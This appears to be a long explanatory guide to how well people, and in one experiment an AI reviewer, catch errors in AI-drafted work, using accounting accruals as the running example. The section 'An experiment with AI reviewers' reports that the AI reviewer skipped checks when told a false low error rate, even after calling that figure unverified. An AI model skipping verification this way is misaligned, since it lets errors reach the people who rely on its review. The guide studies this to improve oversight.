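Dratsch and colleagues compared how accurately 27 radiologists rated mammograms when a suggested rating was right and when it was wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* calls their study the clearest experimental estimate. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated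 82% correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong.

Difficult images are unlikely to explain a drop that large. Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, describes a simulated study of 223 health-care professionals in which wrong AI advice reduced accuracy below the baseline. A reviewer given a wrong draft can therefore be less accurate than one working without a draft.

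The programming results are less clear. Kaufman and Murali suggest that their programmers may lean toward accepting AI-written assertions, but also that disproving a wrong logical statement may take more effort than confirming a right one. Their experiment had no human-written assertions for comparison.

People don't always review work less carefully when they believe AI produced it. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software engineers as they reviewed human-written code, some of which was falsely labeled as AI-generated. The engineers spent more time looking at the labeled code, up to 60% more when it was complex. But their eyes moved over it in much the same way, which the researchers take to mean that they were no more thorough. The researchers didn't measure how many faults the engineers found, so it is unclear whether the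 extra time helped.

### Convincing explanations

AI systems write fluently, and a wrong answer may be harder to doubt when it sounds confident. The studies covered by *Augmentation or erosion?* did not test this directly. The evidence is better on the explanations and sources that come with an answer.

Chanda and colleagues asked the physicians in their study whether each source supported the AI system's answer. In 48 decisions, the physician was right and the system was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no source supported the system's answer, compared with 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The gap is very wide, though the numbers are small and some physicians may have judged a source as supportive because they already found the system's answer convincing.

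Kaufman and Murali varied the comments that explained the assertions programmers were judging. Accurate comments didn't make the programmers' judgments more accurate. Comments that left out one of an assertion's conditions lowered accuracy to 54%, from 63% with no comment. That drop wasn't statistically significant, but the difference between incomplete and accurate comments was. The programmers were also more confident with incomplete comments than with none.

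According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), earlier research found that explanations reduce over-reliance on AI when checking its answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. For an accrual, a pointer to the contract clause that sets the fee would probably make checking easy enough. A paragraph on why the amount is reasonable would give Marta more reasons to agree without helping her check it.

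### Expertise, time and confidence

Reviewers who know the subject usually catch more errors. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though the study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Very experienced radiologists followed wrong suggestions less often than their juniors but still followed many. However, Kaufman and Murali found no link between accuracy and programming experience.

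Experience with AI tools does little to help people catch errors. People who often delegated work to AI agents were no better at fixing the defects, and the physicians in Pakistan did worse when given flawed advice, despite their training.

Reviewers who catch errors also take longer. Programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. They took 123 seconds to reject a wrong assertion and 97 seconds to accept one. These differences don't prove that more time would raise the catch rate, since finding a problem creates work. None of these experiments varied the time allowed. The evidence on time pressure comes from interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues, in which people said they check less when they are rushing. That's believable, and it fits Owen's busy months, but the interviews didn't measure how many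 more errors people miss under a deadline.

A reviewer's confidence is almost useless as a sign of a good review. In 34 of the 43 attempts where a programmer left the hidden defect in, the programmer rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. Asking people how thoroughly they had checked worked somewhat better. Sixteen programmers fixed one hidden defect and missed another, and on average they rated themselves about a point more thorough on the one they fixed. This difference held only between one person's own ratings, so a manager couldn't use them to tell which of two reviewers is more careful.

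### Who answers first

Reviewers who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's have something to compare it with. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which asking people to decide first reduced over-reliance on AI advice.

Answering before seeing the AI's output is only a partial remedy. The teaching experts and the dermatology physicians both did this, yet the experts missed most of the planted errors and the physicians gave up a right answer in 17 of 48 cases. How much it helps depends on how good the first answer is. Owen's figure comes from a contract, so a $100,000 difference stands out. If Marta wrote down a guess for each accrual before opening the AI system's list, her guess might be off by more than that.

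Whether the AI gives its opinion first or second may also matter less for overall accuracy than for catching errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomized trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, in either order. But that result averages over right and wrong advice, and a company that relies on review as a safeguard needs to know what happens when the advice is wrong.

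### When errors are rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, and the share of targets that participants missed rose fourfold. Other laboratory studies found that untrained searchers missed 40% or more of the targets when 10% or fewer of the images contained one, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

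*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that the effect occurs in trained radiologists and airport security officers too, whose targets are rare in their actual work. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, screening in North America finds about three or four cancers per 1,000 women.

Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. An early explanation was that people who rarely find anything become readier to answer "nothing there." A newer one, in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, is that their attention drifts from the task. The remedy would be a different standard for approval if the first explanation is right, and a different review routine if the second is.

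Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people catch more targets, including making them slow down and having two people search together. Only one raised the catch rate. It gave people short bursts of searching in which targets were common and they were told whether they had been right, but it also raised false alarms.

Adding reviewers can even make things worse if the majority decides. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analyzed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10% were cancerous, individuals missed 51% of them, and a majority vote of seven missed more. The arithmetic is simple for three independent reviewers who each have a catch rate of *c*:

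catch rate of the majority = 3*c*² − 2*c*³

The majority-vote rate is lower than *c* whenever *c* is below one half. Three reviewers like Marta, who each catch 20% of errors, would catch only about 10% by majority vote. If a single flag were enough to start an investigation, they would catch 49%, but with more false alarms. The 49% figure assumes that they miss errors independently, but three people who all judge by plausibility will probably miss many of the same ones.

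None of these experiments involved reviewing AI work. The nearest evidence comes from Dissanayake and colleagues, who sometimes gave programmers a task in which the agent's code visibly failed. When the very next task contained a hidden defect, programmers fixed it in 12 of 24 attempts. When a task with sound code came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. Only six people were in the second group, and the researchers call the result suggestive. It fits the idea that a run of good output makes reviewers less careful, but the experiment didn't vary how often the agent was wrong.

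If rarity has the same effect on accrual reviews, reviewers will catch a smaller share of errors as the AI system improves. Take the reviewer with a 44% catch rate and suppose that a new model cuts the error rate from 5% to 1%. With the same catch rate, the escape rate would fall from 2.8% to about 0.6%. If the catch rate halved to 22% because errors had become so scarce, the escape rate would be about 0.8%, still far below the original 2.8%. The effect should be stronger for Marta, who scans for something odd, than for Owen, who compares two numbers every time. Boredom could still lead Owen to stop opening the contracts.

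### Why the 44% doesn't transfer

Catch rates vary so much between tasks, even within one experiment, that the average from one job poorly predicts the rate on another. Dissanayake and colleagues found that programmers fixed 75% of the defects in the billing task but 8% in another, although both were short Python functions. With a different six tasks, the overall figure of 39% could have been much higher or lower.

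A company with Marta's problem also differs from the *EduPanel* experiment in ways that could make its catch rate higher or lower. Checking a contract gives a firmer answer than judging teaching quality, so a reviewer who uses the contracts should do better than 44%. But errors were more common in the experiment, where the researchers had altered 34 of the 120 scores that the experts saw (28%, including those they later discarded), while only 5% of the accruals are wrong. The experts also knew they were in a study and had instructions to verify, whereas Marta has a deadline and a list that has usually been fine. The experts caught larger errors more often, but that pattern can't be converted to dollars either, because no dollar amount corresponds to two points on a five-point scale.

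The catch rate also depends on the AI system. Kaufman and Murali's faulty assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are several generations old, and in the study of physicians in Pakistan, researchers had written errors into the advice. Newer models make fewer mistakes, and those that remain may be harder to see because the obvious ones are gone. A company that wants to know its own catch rate has to test its own reviewers on errors like those its current system makes.

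## Deciding how many errors the review must catch

Measuring a catch rate is useful only if the company knows what rate it needs. Owen's 90% would be too low if the AI system got half its drafts wrong, and Marta's 20% might be enough if errors were rare. The company can work out the rate it needs in five steps: list the ways an output can be wrong, grade them by harm, estimate how often each one occurs, decide how many errors may get past review, and calculate the catch rate from those figures.

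### Listing and grading the errors

An accrual can have the wrong amount, fall in the wrong month, or cover a cost the company doesn't owe. The AI system can also leave a supplier out. Omissions can cause most of the harm. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) graded AI advice on real consultations between doctors and specialists. According to *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), the advice could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors.

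A company can borrow its severity grades from medicine. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) used a World Health Organization scale that runs from no harm through mild, moderate and severe harm to death. When two clinicians disagreed about a grade, the researchers kept the more severe one. The same rule makes sense for a company if underrating a harm does more damage than checking too carefully. The company also has to decide what not to list as an error. *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients* sorts mistakes in AI-written patient documents by type and by three levels of severity, but doesn't count every addition to the source document as a mistake, because patients need explanations that the source lacks.

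Grading errors by the harm they could do changes which system looks best. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026) ranked 32 voice systems once by accuracy and once by this measure of harm. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.48, where 1 would mean the same order.

### Estimating the error rate

To estimate the error rate, someone should redo a random sample of drafts from the source documents, with more time than the reviewer gets. The reviewer's own count is a poor substitute because it leaves out the errors she missed. Marta found 4 errors in 400 drafts, which would put the error rate at 1%. A company that tolerated 1% would then conclude that it needed no review.

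A small sample gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. If 5 of 100 sampled drafts are wrong, the true rate could plausibly be between 1.6% and 11.3%. To meet a 1% tolerance, the review might need to catch anywhere from 39% to 91% of errors, so a careful company would plan for the upper end until it had checked more drafts.

Finding missing suppliers requires a different sample. The PCAOB's audit sampling standard, *AS 2315*, warns that an auditor can't detect omitted items by sampling the recorded ones, and suggests sampling from a source that includes them, such as later payments. The company could sample invoices it paid in the following two months and check whether each one should have had an accrual.

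The company must also express the error rate and the tolerable escape rate in the same unit, such as per note or per sentence. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* describes a pilot study of 356 AI-drafted medical notes, in which 11.5% of notes contained a hallucination (something the AI made up) and 5.3% contained an error that could have caused serious or imminent harm if left uncorrected. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a larger evaluation, by Asgari and colleagues, in which 1.47% of sentences contained a hallucination. At that rate, more than a third of 30-sentence notes would contain one if the errors occurred independently.

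### Calculating the required catch rate

Rearranging the formula for the escape rate gives:

required catch rate = 1 − (tolerable escape rate ÷ error rate)

Suppose the company decides that at most 1% of accruals, or 4 of the 400, may still be wrong after review. With an error rate of 5%, the review must catch 1 − (1% ÷ 5%), or 80%, of the errors. That is 16 of the 20, so Owen's review is good enough and Marta's isn't. If the error rate rose to 10%, the review would have to catch 90% of the errors to leave only four, while at 2% it would have to catch only half.

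The same calculation can also give the highest AI error rate at which a reviewer would keep escapes within 1%. With Owen's catch rate of 90%, that limit is 10%. It is 1.8% for the teaching experts in *EduPanel*, who caught 44% of errors, and 1.25% for Marta.

Each kind of error needs its own calculation. Suppose a closer look finds missing suppliers and wrong department codes, which the count of 20 left out. The company tolerates few missing suppliers because the sums involved could be any size, but it hardly minds wrong codes.

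| Kind of error | Error rate | Tolerable escape rate | Required catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount wrong by $100,000 | 5% | 1% | 80% |
| Supplier left out | 1% | 0.25% | 75% |
| Wrong department code | 8% | 10% | none |

Owen catches 90% of the wrong amounts, but his review fails because he catches none of the missing suppliers. If the company pooled all three kinds of error, it would need to catch only about 20% of them, which it could do by correcting department codes alone.

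The formula gives an average, so a review that catches 80% of errors will, by chance, leave more than four wrong accruals in about 37% of months. To leave four or fewer in 95% of months, the reviewer needs a catch rate of about 90%.

### Choosing the tolerable escape rate

The 1% may also be too generous. If a single $100,000 error is material, the company presumably wants none to escape. No review can guarantee that, but the company could ask for a 95% chance that the review catches all 20 errors. The reviewer would then need a catch rate of 99.7%, far above what people achieved in the experiments. The company would need a better AI system or a second check to close that gap, because telling Owen to be more careful won't be enough.

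The tolerable rates of 5% and 10% in the auditing standard AS 2315 refer to how often staff may depart from a prescribed control, and the PCAOB expects only some of these departures to cause misstatements. If the company used 5% as its tolerable escape rate, it could leave every wrong accrual in the ledger.

A formula in the standard's appendix gives the largest acceptable chance that the final test misses a misstatement. The auditor divides the risk they can accept by the chance that a misstatement arises and gets past all the earlier checks. In one of the standard's examples, the acceptable risk is 5% and a misstatement is treated as certain to arise. The company's controls would miss it half the time, and the auditor's broader comparisons would miss it 30% of the time. The final test may then have up to a 33% chance of missing it (5% ÷ (50% × 30%)).

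A company with two checks can do the same. If staff later compare the ledger with suppliers' statements and find half of the errors Owen missed, he can miss 1% ÷ (5% × 50%), or 40%, of the errors and needs to catch only 60%. This works only if the two checks miss errors independently. If an unclear contract misleads both Owen and the supplier, the second check adds little.

### What checking is worth

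The company can also derive its tolerable escape rate from costs. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search, using mathematics that B. O. Koopman set out in a 1946 report for the US Navy. If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is

chance of finding it = 1 − e^(−*V*/*k*)

where *k* is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. If *k* is 5 minutes, the reviewer has a 63% chance after 5 minutes, 86% after 10 and 95% after 15. Each minute adds less than the one before.

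Repairing an error that the reviewer finds costs *R* minutes. An error that escapes costs someone *c* minutes later, so each catch saves *c* − *R*. In the first minute, the chance of finding an error that is there is roughly 1/*k*. Checking is worth starting only if the error rate is high enough for that minute to save more than a minute of later work:

break-even error rate = *k* ÷ (*c* − *R*)

In Lijo's example, checking an output (*k*) takes 5 minutes, repairing an error caught in review takes 10 minutes, and undoing one that review misses takes 600 minutes. The break-even error rate is 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or about 0.85%. If the AI system is wrong less often than that, checking takes more time than it saves.

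Above the break-even rate, the reviewer should continue until another minute of checking would save only a minute:

best checking time = *k* × ln(error rate ÷ break-even rate)

For the accruals, this is 5 × ln(5% ÷ 0.85%), or about 9 minutes per draft and 59 hours for all 400. By then the reviewer has caught 83% of the errors, and 0.85% of the drafts are still wrong. The break-even rate of 0.85% is thus the tolerable escape rate that the costs imply, and putting it into the formula for the required catch rate also gives 83%.

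Without checking, the 20 errors would create 200 hours of later work each month. With the best amount of checking, the total falls to about 96 hours, including time spent on review, repairs and the errors that still escape.

*c* is the hardest input to estimate. Ten hours might be enough to correct an entry the next month, but not to restate published accounts. If an escaped error took 100 hours to fix, the best checking time would rise to about 20 minutes per draft, or 136 hours a month, and the tolerable escape rate would fall to 0.08%. Misestimating *c* by a factor of ten changes the best checking time by a factor of only 2.3, but the tolerable escape rate by a factor of ten.

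### Why a better AI saves time first

Lijo's most surprising result is that a better AI system doesn't at first lead to fewer escaped errors. The reviewer responds to it by checking less:

| AI error rate | Best checking time per draft | Time for 400 drafts | Catch rate | Escape rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 min | 82 hours | 92% | 0.85% |
| 5% | 8.9 min | 59 hours | 83% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 min | 29 hours | 58% | 0.85% |
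| 1% | 0.8 min | 6 hours | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | none | none | 0.5% |

The escape rate falls only once the error rate is below 0.85%, at which point the reviewer stops checking. The company needs a long run of checked drafts without an error to know that the error rate is that low. A company that wants more accurate accounts sooner has to keep up the checking. If reviewers still spent 8.9 minutes per draft once the error rate had fallen to 2%, the escape rate would drop to 0.34%, but the company would not save the 30 hours a month it otherwise could.

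Making errors easier to find lets reviewers work faster and miss fewer of them. Suppose the AI system links each accrual to the contract clause behind it, and this halves *k* to 2.5 minutes. The best checking time falls from 59 to 41 hours a month, and the escape rate halves. *The Checking Problem* (2026) advises regulated firms to ask AI vendors whether a reviewer can trace the system's citations, since the cost of checking may determine whether the tool is worth using. It argues that full review isn't worthwhile where checking takes nearly as much effort as doing the work, as in judgment-heavy tasks.

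### Why over-trust looks efficient

A reviewer who thinks the AI system is better than it is will check too little. If Owen believed only 0.5% of the drafts were wrong, he would reasonably skip the review. The company would save 62 hours a month in reviewing and repairs, but the extra escaped errors would take up 166 hours later. A manager who measured only how quickly Owen approved the batch would mistake this for an improvement.

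Overestimating the error rate wastes less time than underestimating it by the same factor. If Owen thought half the drafts were wrong, ten times the true rate, he would spend about 20 minutes on each, and the company would waste 47 hours a month overall. If he thought the rate was a tenth of the true one, the company would waste 104 hours a month.

A reviewer can also check too little without misjudging the AI system, because other people bear much of the harm from errors. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models workers who choose how much to check based on the effort it takes them and their own losses from errors. In the accrual example, suppose an escaped error takes up one hour of Marta's time and nine hours of her colleagues' time. Her break-even rate is then 5 ÷ (60 − 10), or 10%, so at an error rate of 5%, checking takes her more time than it saves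 her. The paper also shows that a small change in a worker's ability, or in the AI system's, can make the worker switch abruptly from checking to not checking.

An experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues gives some evidence that people can work faster but less accurately with AI. Consultants did a task that the researchers had chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Those without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and some training in prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. Lijo calculates that using GPT-4 saved time overall only if someone could correct a wrong answer in less than about 47 minutes. The consultants may have trusted GPT-4 too much, or they may have known the risk and accepted it because they had little to lose from a wrong answer in an experiment.

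### An experiment with AI reviewers

Lijo tested the model on AI reviewers, so the results are not direct evidence about people. The reviewer was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. It checked short briefs, each giving nine financial figures for three companies, and it could look up the correct figures in the companies' filings one line at a time. Some briefs contained one planted error. The instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and a missed error as 10 hours, so looking up all nine lines (27 minutes) was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of the briefs were wrong.

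When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose, but not in the gradual way the model predicts. In 96% of the reviews, it looked up either every line or none. At an error rate of 2%, it looked up nothing in three-quarters of the reviews. At 5%, it looked up every line in just over half of them, and from 10% upward it did so in all of them. Partial checking would have helped, since a single lookup caught 32% of the planted errors and three caught 48%.

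People may take similar shortcuts. In *Limits to human optimization in inspection performance* (2001), ten people searched for possible defects and decided which ones were real. They took some account of the odds and costs, but often followed simple rules, such as always stopping after one scan.

Lijo then gave the AI reviewer 40 briefs from a batch in which 30% were wrong. The reviewer let no errors through when it was told the true rate. When it was told that only 3% were wrong, it made no lookups in 29 of the 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with an error. By the time values in the instructions, giving the reviewer the false rate saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes later. The reviewer missed errors only because it didn't look, since it corrected the wrong figure whenever it looked up a line that exposed it.

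Warning the reviewer barely helped. In another 40 reviews, Lijo added an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of them, the reviewer called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing. A company that uses AI reviewers should therefore be careful about putting an error rate in the reviewers' instructions unless it has measured that rate on its own drafts.

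This small study of one model, which was given explicit costs, supports the claim that over-trust makes work faster but worse. It couldn't test whether the number of missed errors stays constant as the AI improves, because nine lookups were enough to catch every planted error. Most companies rely on human reviewers, who don't have explicit costs for errors and may respond less predictably to a stated error rate.

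### When more time doesn't help

The search formula describes some reviews better than others. Suppose Marta spends one minute on each accrual and Owen spends ten. A *k* of about 4.4 minutes would fit both catch rates. The formula would then predict that Marta could match Owen by reading each line of her list for ten minutes. She couldn't, because the contract price isn't on the list. More time has limits for Owen too, because once he has compared the accrual with the contract, looking at it longer won't reveal a clause he has misread.

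Lijo tried two other search curves and found that the best checking time no longer followed the simple rule, so a company should measure how the catch rate of its own review method changes with time before using the formula to set a schedule. The warning about over-trust held up better. In all 12 comparisons, the over-trusting reviewer was at least as fast and let through at least as many errors, and in 11 the reviewer was faster and let through more.

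The formulas also treat the catch rate as independent of the error rate. But reviewers may miss a larger share of errors as errors become rarer, so the company should measure the catch rate again whenever the AI system improves a lot.

Lijo's model allows only one error per draft. Suppose 10 of the 20 wrong accruals have two errors each, and a reviewer has an 80% chance of catching each error. The reviewer fully corrects only 64% of the accruals with two errors. On average, 5.6 accruals are still wrong after review, instead of 4, and the escape rate is 1.4%. The escape rate would be higher if the reviewer tended to stop after finding one error.

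### Rare disasters

Both methods rely on averages, which are a poor guide to rare, very costly errors. Suppose that about once a year, one of the company's 4,800 drafts contains an error big enough to make the company break the terms of its bank loans. This raises the error rate from 5% to 5.02% and the required catch rate from 80% to 80.1%. But a review that catches 80% of such errors would let one through about every five years.

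Including the hours lost to a disaster in the model only partly solves the problem. The model treats one error that wastes 10,000 hours as equal to a thousand errors that waste ten hours each, although the company might survive the small errors but not the large one. For disasters, it makes more sense to decide how often one may get past review. If the AI makes one disastrous error a year and the company will accept missing one every 50 years, the review must catch 98% of them.

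The company can't judge how exposed it is from the overall error rate. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) gave 21 openly available AI models 10,000 factual questions and graded the errors from 0 to 4 by severity. Of the 210 possible pairs of models, 85 had similar error rates but clearly different patterns of severity. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B were both wrong 58.6% of the time, but with each extra point of severity, errors became about 13 times rarer for Ministral and only 4.5 times rarer for DeepSeek. The ranking of models changed a great deal when Wang used a coarser severity scale, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

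Wang also tried to predict how many severe errors each model would make on hard questions from its errors on easy ones. The forecast came within a factor of 1.5 for only 4 of the 21 models and was too low for the other 17. A company that has seen only small errors therefore can't safely use them to predict large ones.

The company may do better to identify the drafts that could cause a disaster and check them separately. The PCAOB similarly says auditors should individually examine items for which they can't justify the risk of relying on a sample, such as those where one misstatement could exceed the tolerable amount. The company could give every accrual above $5 million a second full review. That would miss an accrual that was drafted as a small amount but should have been $5 million, so the company would also need a list of its largest contracts.

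### One fault in every draft

Averages also work poorly when a single fault affects the whole batch. Suppose an update causes the AI system to use last year's prices, which makes all 400 accruals $5,000 too low. The total error is $2 million, the same as the 20 errors of $100,000 combined. Each difference is far below Owen's $50,000 threshold, so he could review every draft as instructed and approve them all.

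Even without a threshold, the reviewer's misses would no longer be independent. If Owen has the old price list too, he will miss the fault 400 times. A catch rate of 80% could then mean that he catches everything in four months out of five and nothing in the fifth. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) includes this kind of shared failure in its model of AI systems that check one another. In that model, the checker is wrong 2% of the time in ordinary cases, but in the worst case it is always wrong when the failure is shared.

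A repeated fault can also be easier to find than scattered ones, because the reviewer only has to notice it once. If Marta had an independent 20% chance of spotting it in each draft, she would have a 99% chance of seeing it at least once in 20 drafts. But she would then have to ask what caused the error and whether it affected the other drafts. AS 2315 has auditors consider the nature and cause of misstatements as well as their number and size. If Marta corrected only the accrual she caught, the other 399 would still be wrong in the ledger.

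## Writing down what the reviewer must examine

The company's written procedure for both managers reads "review accruals for reasonableness and sign." Owen does much more than that, but only by habit. If he left, his replacement could follow the procedure exactly and review the way Marta does. A useful specification has enough detail for another competent person to repeat the review and find mostly the same errors.

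The company can build one from the list of possible errors it used to set its catch rates. For each kind of error, it writes down what evidence would expose the error, where to find that evidence, how closely to look, what to do about a mismatch and what to record:

| Kind of error | Evidence that would expose it | Source | Level of detail | If it doesn't match | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
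| Wrong amount | Price times quantity delivered | Signed contract with amendments; timesheets or delivery notes | Every accrual | Find the cause of any difference over $50,000 | Clause, both amounts, cause |
| Wrong month | Dates of the work | Timesheets or delivery notes | Every accrual | Move the cost to the right month | Dates of the work |
| Cost not owed | An invoice already in the ledger, or an expired contract | Invoice list; contract end date | Every accrual | Remove the accrual | Invoice number or end date |
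| Supplier left out | Work under way but no accrual | Contract register; open purchase orders | Every supplier on either list | Draft the accrual by hand | Reason for each absence |
| Wrong method | A rule that doesn't fit the contract | The company's accounting policy | Each type of contract | Redo every accrual of that type | Type, rule, date of the check |

The $50,000 is Owen's current threshold. He already does most of the work needed to check amounts, but he has no steps for catching missing suppliers or wrong methods. Neither manager checks what the AI system read before drafting.

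### Checking what went into the AI system

An AI system can do the arithmetic correctly and still produce a wrong accrual from an outdated contract, so the review should start with the inputs. Suppose the company's contract register lists 430 active contracts and the AI system's log shows it read 424. Comparing the two lists takes a few minutes and identifies the six missing contracts before anyone looks at an amount. The comparison should also cover amendments, and Owen should check his own copies the same way, because outdated ones caused his false alarms.

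Matching the lists doesn't show that the system read the files correctly. The Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a joint body of five accounting, auditing and finance associations, gives an example in *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026). A legal team used an AI tool to find the clauses that let either side end a supplier contract. The tool was accurate on clean PDFs but much less so on scanned faxes, so the team began sending doubtful faxes to a person. Later, a vendor's update to the text-recognition software made the results worse, and the team went back to the old version within 24 hours. For the accruals, this suggests that if a contract is a scan, the reviewer should read the scanned page instead of the text the system extracted from it.

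COSO also suggests that a person check any item for which the system reports low confidence. That helps, but COSO warns that generative AI can be "confidently wrong," and a reviewer who sees only low-confidence items will miss any fee that the system misread with high confidence. The company could also have the reviewer check a random sample of 20 high-confidence items each month. If 5% of such items were wrong, the sample would contain at least one error about 64% of the time.

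Outside auditors have a similar duty when they use automated tools themselves. According to CalCPA, an association of California accountants, auditors who feed a company's data into such a tool must get evidence that the data are accurate and complete.

### Assumptions and methods

Some accruals are for services with no fixed price. Suppose a law firm charges $500 an hour, and the AI system assumes the firm worked the same 300 hours as last month. Owen can find the rate in the contract but not the hours. The specification should list the hours as an assumption that he must check by asking the law firm for its unbilled time. The rate also shows how exact the answer has to be. An error of 200 hours would change the accrual by $100,000, so a count that is right to within 20 hours is good enough.

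For an estimate with several assumptions, the reviewer can change each assumption in turn to see how much the total changes, then spend the most time on those that could change it by a material amount. COSO recommends this kind of analysis, along with comparing forecasts to actual results. Owen could compare last month's accruals with the invoices that have arrived since. He'd be too late to correct last month's ledger, but he might find an assumption that is wrong every month.

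A wrong method is harder to spot because every number in the calculation may be right. Suppose a company's software supplier charges $1.2 million a year for maintenance and bills in December. The AI system accrues nothing in March because no bill is due. But the company used $100,000 of the service that month and should record the cost.

Owen can check the method once for each type of contract rather than 400 times. He can sort the contracts into types, such as fixed monthly fees, hourly rates and annual fees billed at year-end, and confirm which rule the AI system applies to each. He should repeat this whenever someone changes the model or its instructions. He also has to confirm that the system assigned each contract to the right type, because otherwise it may apply a sound rule to the wrong contract.

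### Missing and unreviewed items

To find an omission, the reviewer has to start from a list that the AI system didn't write. For accruals, the contract register and the open purchase orders are good lists to use. If a supplier on those lists is missing from the batch, the reviewer needs a reason, such as that the supplier did no work that month. This check would still miss a supplier with neither a contract nor a purchase order, which the company could find only later, from a payment.

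COSO describes a case much like this, in which an accounting team used AI to accrue expenses from past invoice patterns. When one supplier switched from monthly to quarterly billing, the system didn't detect the change and didn't record the monthly accrual. The team noticed the omission when it compared that month's figures with its expectations, but the omission delayed closing the accounts and contributed to an adjustment the next month. The team then added alerts for changes in billing patterns, a monthly review of the accrual logic, and variance thresholds that trigger an investigation.

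Comparing totals worked there, but it only works when the missing amount is large enough to stand out. A finance chief who asks only about differences above $3 million won't notice a missing $100,000. The team's new alerts might also miss a supplier with no billing history. Checking the batch against a list of suppliers would catch both omissions, whatever the amount.

The specification also has to account for every draft. If there are 400 drafts, the outcomes should add up to 400, for example 372 approved, 18 corrected and 10 unresolved. Leaving the 10 unresolved drafts out of the ledger isn't a safe default, because failing to record an accrual the company owes is also an error. It's better for the finance chief to decide what to do with them, and for the sign-off to include the number of drafts nobody finished reviewing.

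An approval also has to apply to the version that reaches the ledger. If the AI system redrafts an accrual after Owen has approved it, his check doesn't cover the new version. The company can prevent this by locking the batch before the review begins.

### Forming an expectation before seeing the draft

The specification should tell the reviewer to work out what the company owes before looking at the AI system's figure. The company could show Owen the supplier, the contract and the dates of the work, and reveal the AI system's figure only after he has entered his own.

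Many review screens do the opposite. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes software in Catalonia that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. Staff see the prediction first and press one button to confirm it or another to change it, without stating their own judgment. They agree with the software 96.8% of the time, although only 18% of its positive predictions are correct. The agreement rate doesn't prove that staff are careless, since they may have made many of the same predictions themselves. But the researchers suspect this design encourages people to comply.

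Even people who answer first tend to move toward the AI's answer afterward. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured this in pathology experts with a score called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (AI's answer − first answer)

A score of 0 means that the expert ignored the AI, and 1 means that the expert adopted its answer. The average was 0.51, so the experts moved about halfway toward the AI's answer, which had more influence when they were under time pressure. Averaging two rough estimates can be sensible, but it makes no sense for an accrual. If the contract amount is $150,000 and the draft shows $50,000, recording $100,000 would still leave the ledger $50,000 off. The specification should therefore require the reviewer to find out which figure is wrong and prohibit averaging the two.

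Asking for an expectation first also has drawbacks. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), a study of radiology, participants who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They also found its advice less useful, and when they disagreed with it, they were less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. A reviewer who commits to a number may defend it, so the specification can require a second person to settle any difference that the documents don't explain.

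In the same study, answering first took no extra time. That probably wouldn't hold for Marta, because people reading medical images have to study the image whether or not they answer first, whereas she currently doesn't open the contracts. If Owen spends ten minutes on each accrual and Marta spends one, his review takes about 67 hours a month and hers takes about 7. Most of the extra 60 hours is spent working out an independent figure, and doing so before seeing the draft adds very little.

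The reviewer should also not share the expectation with the AI system until it has finished drafting. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* found that what a clinician tells an AI system can improve or worsen its advice. In that work, the system had instructions to ask clinicians whether they wanted to share their own assessments before it began its analysis. If Owen typed his expected amount into the system first, the draft might match his figure only because he had entered it.

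### Skill, time and authority

A good procedure will fail if the reviewer can't understand the contract they're checking, has too little time or lacks the authority to reject a draft. *Article 26* of the European Union's AI Act requires organizations that use AI systems classed as high-risk to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

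A competent reviewer of the accruals can interpret pricing clauses and amendments and knows the company's accounting policy. A job title is weak evidence of either. Owen has the title and the experience, yet he misread two contracts. Before appointing a reviewer, the company could test candidates on ten old contracts whose correct amounts it already knows.

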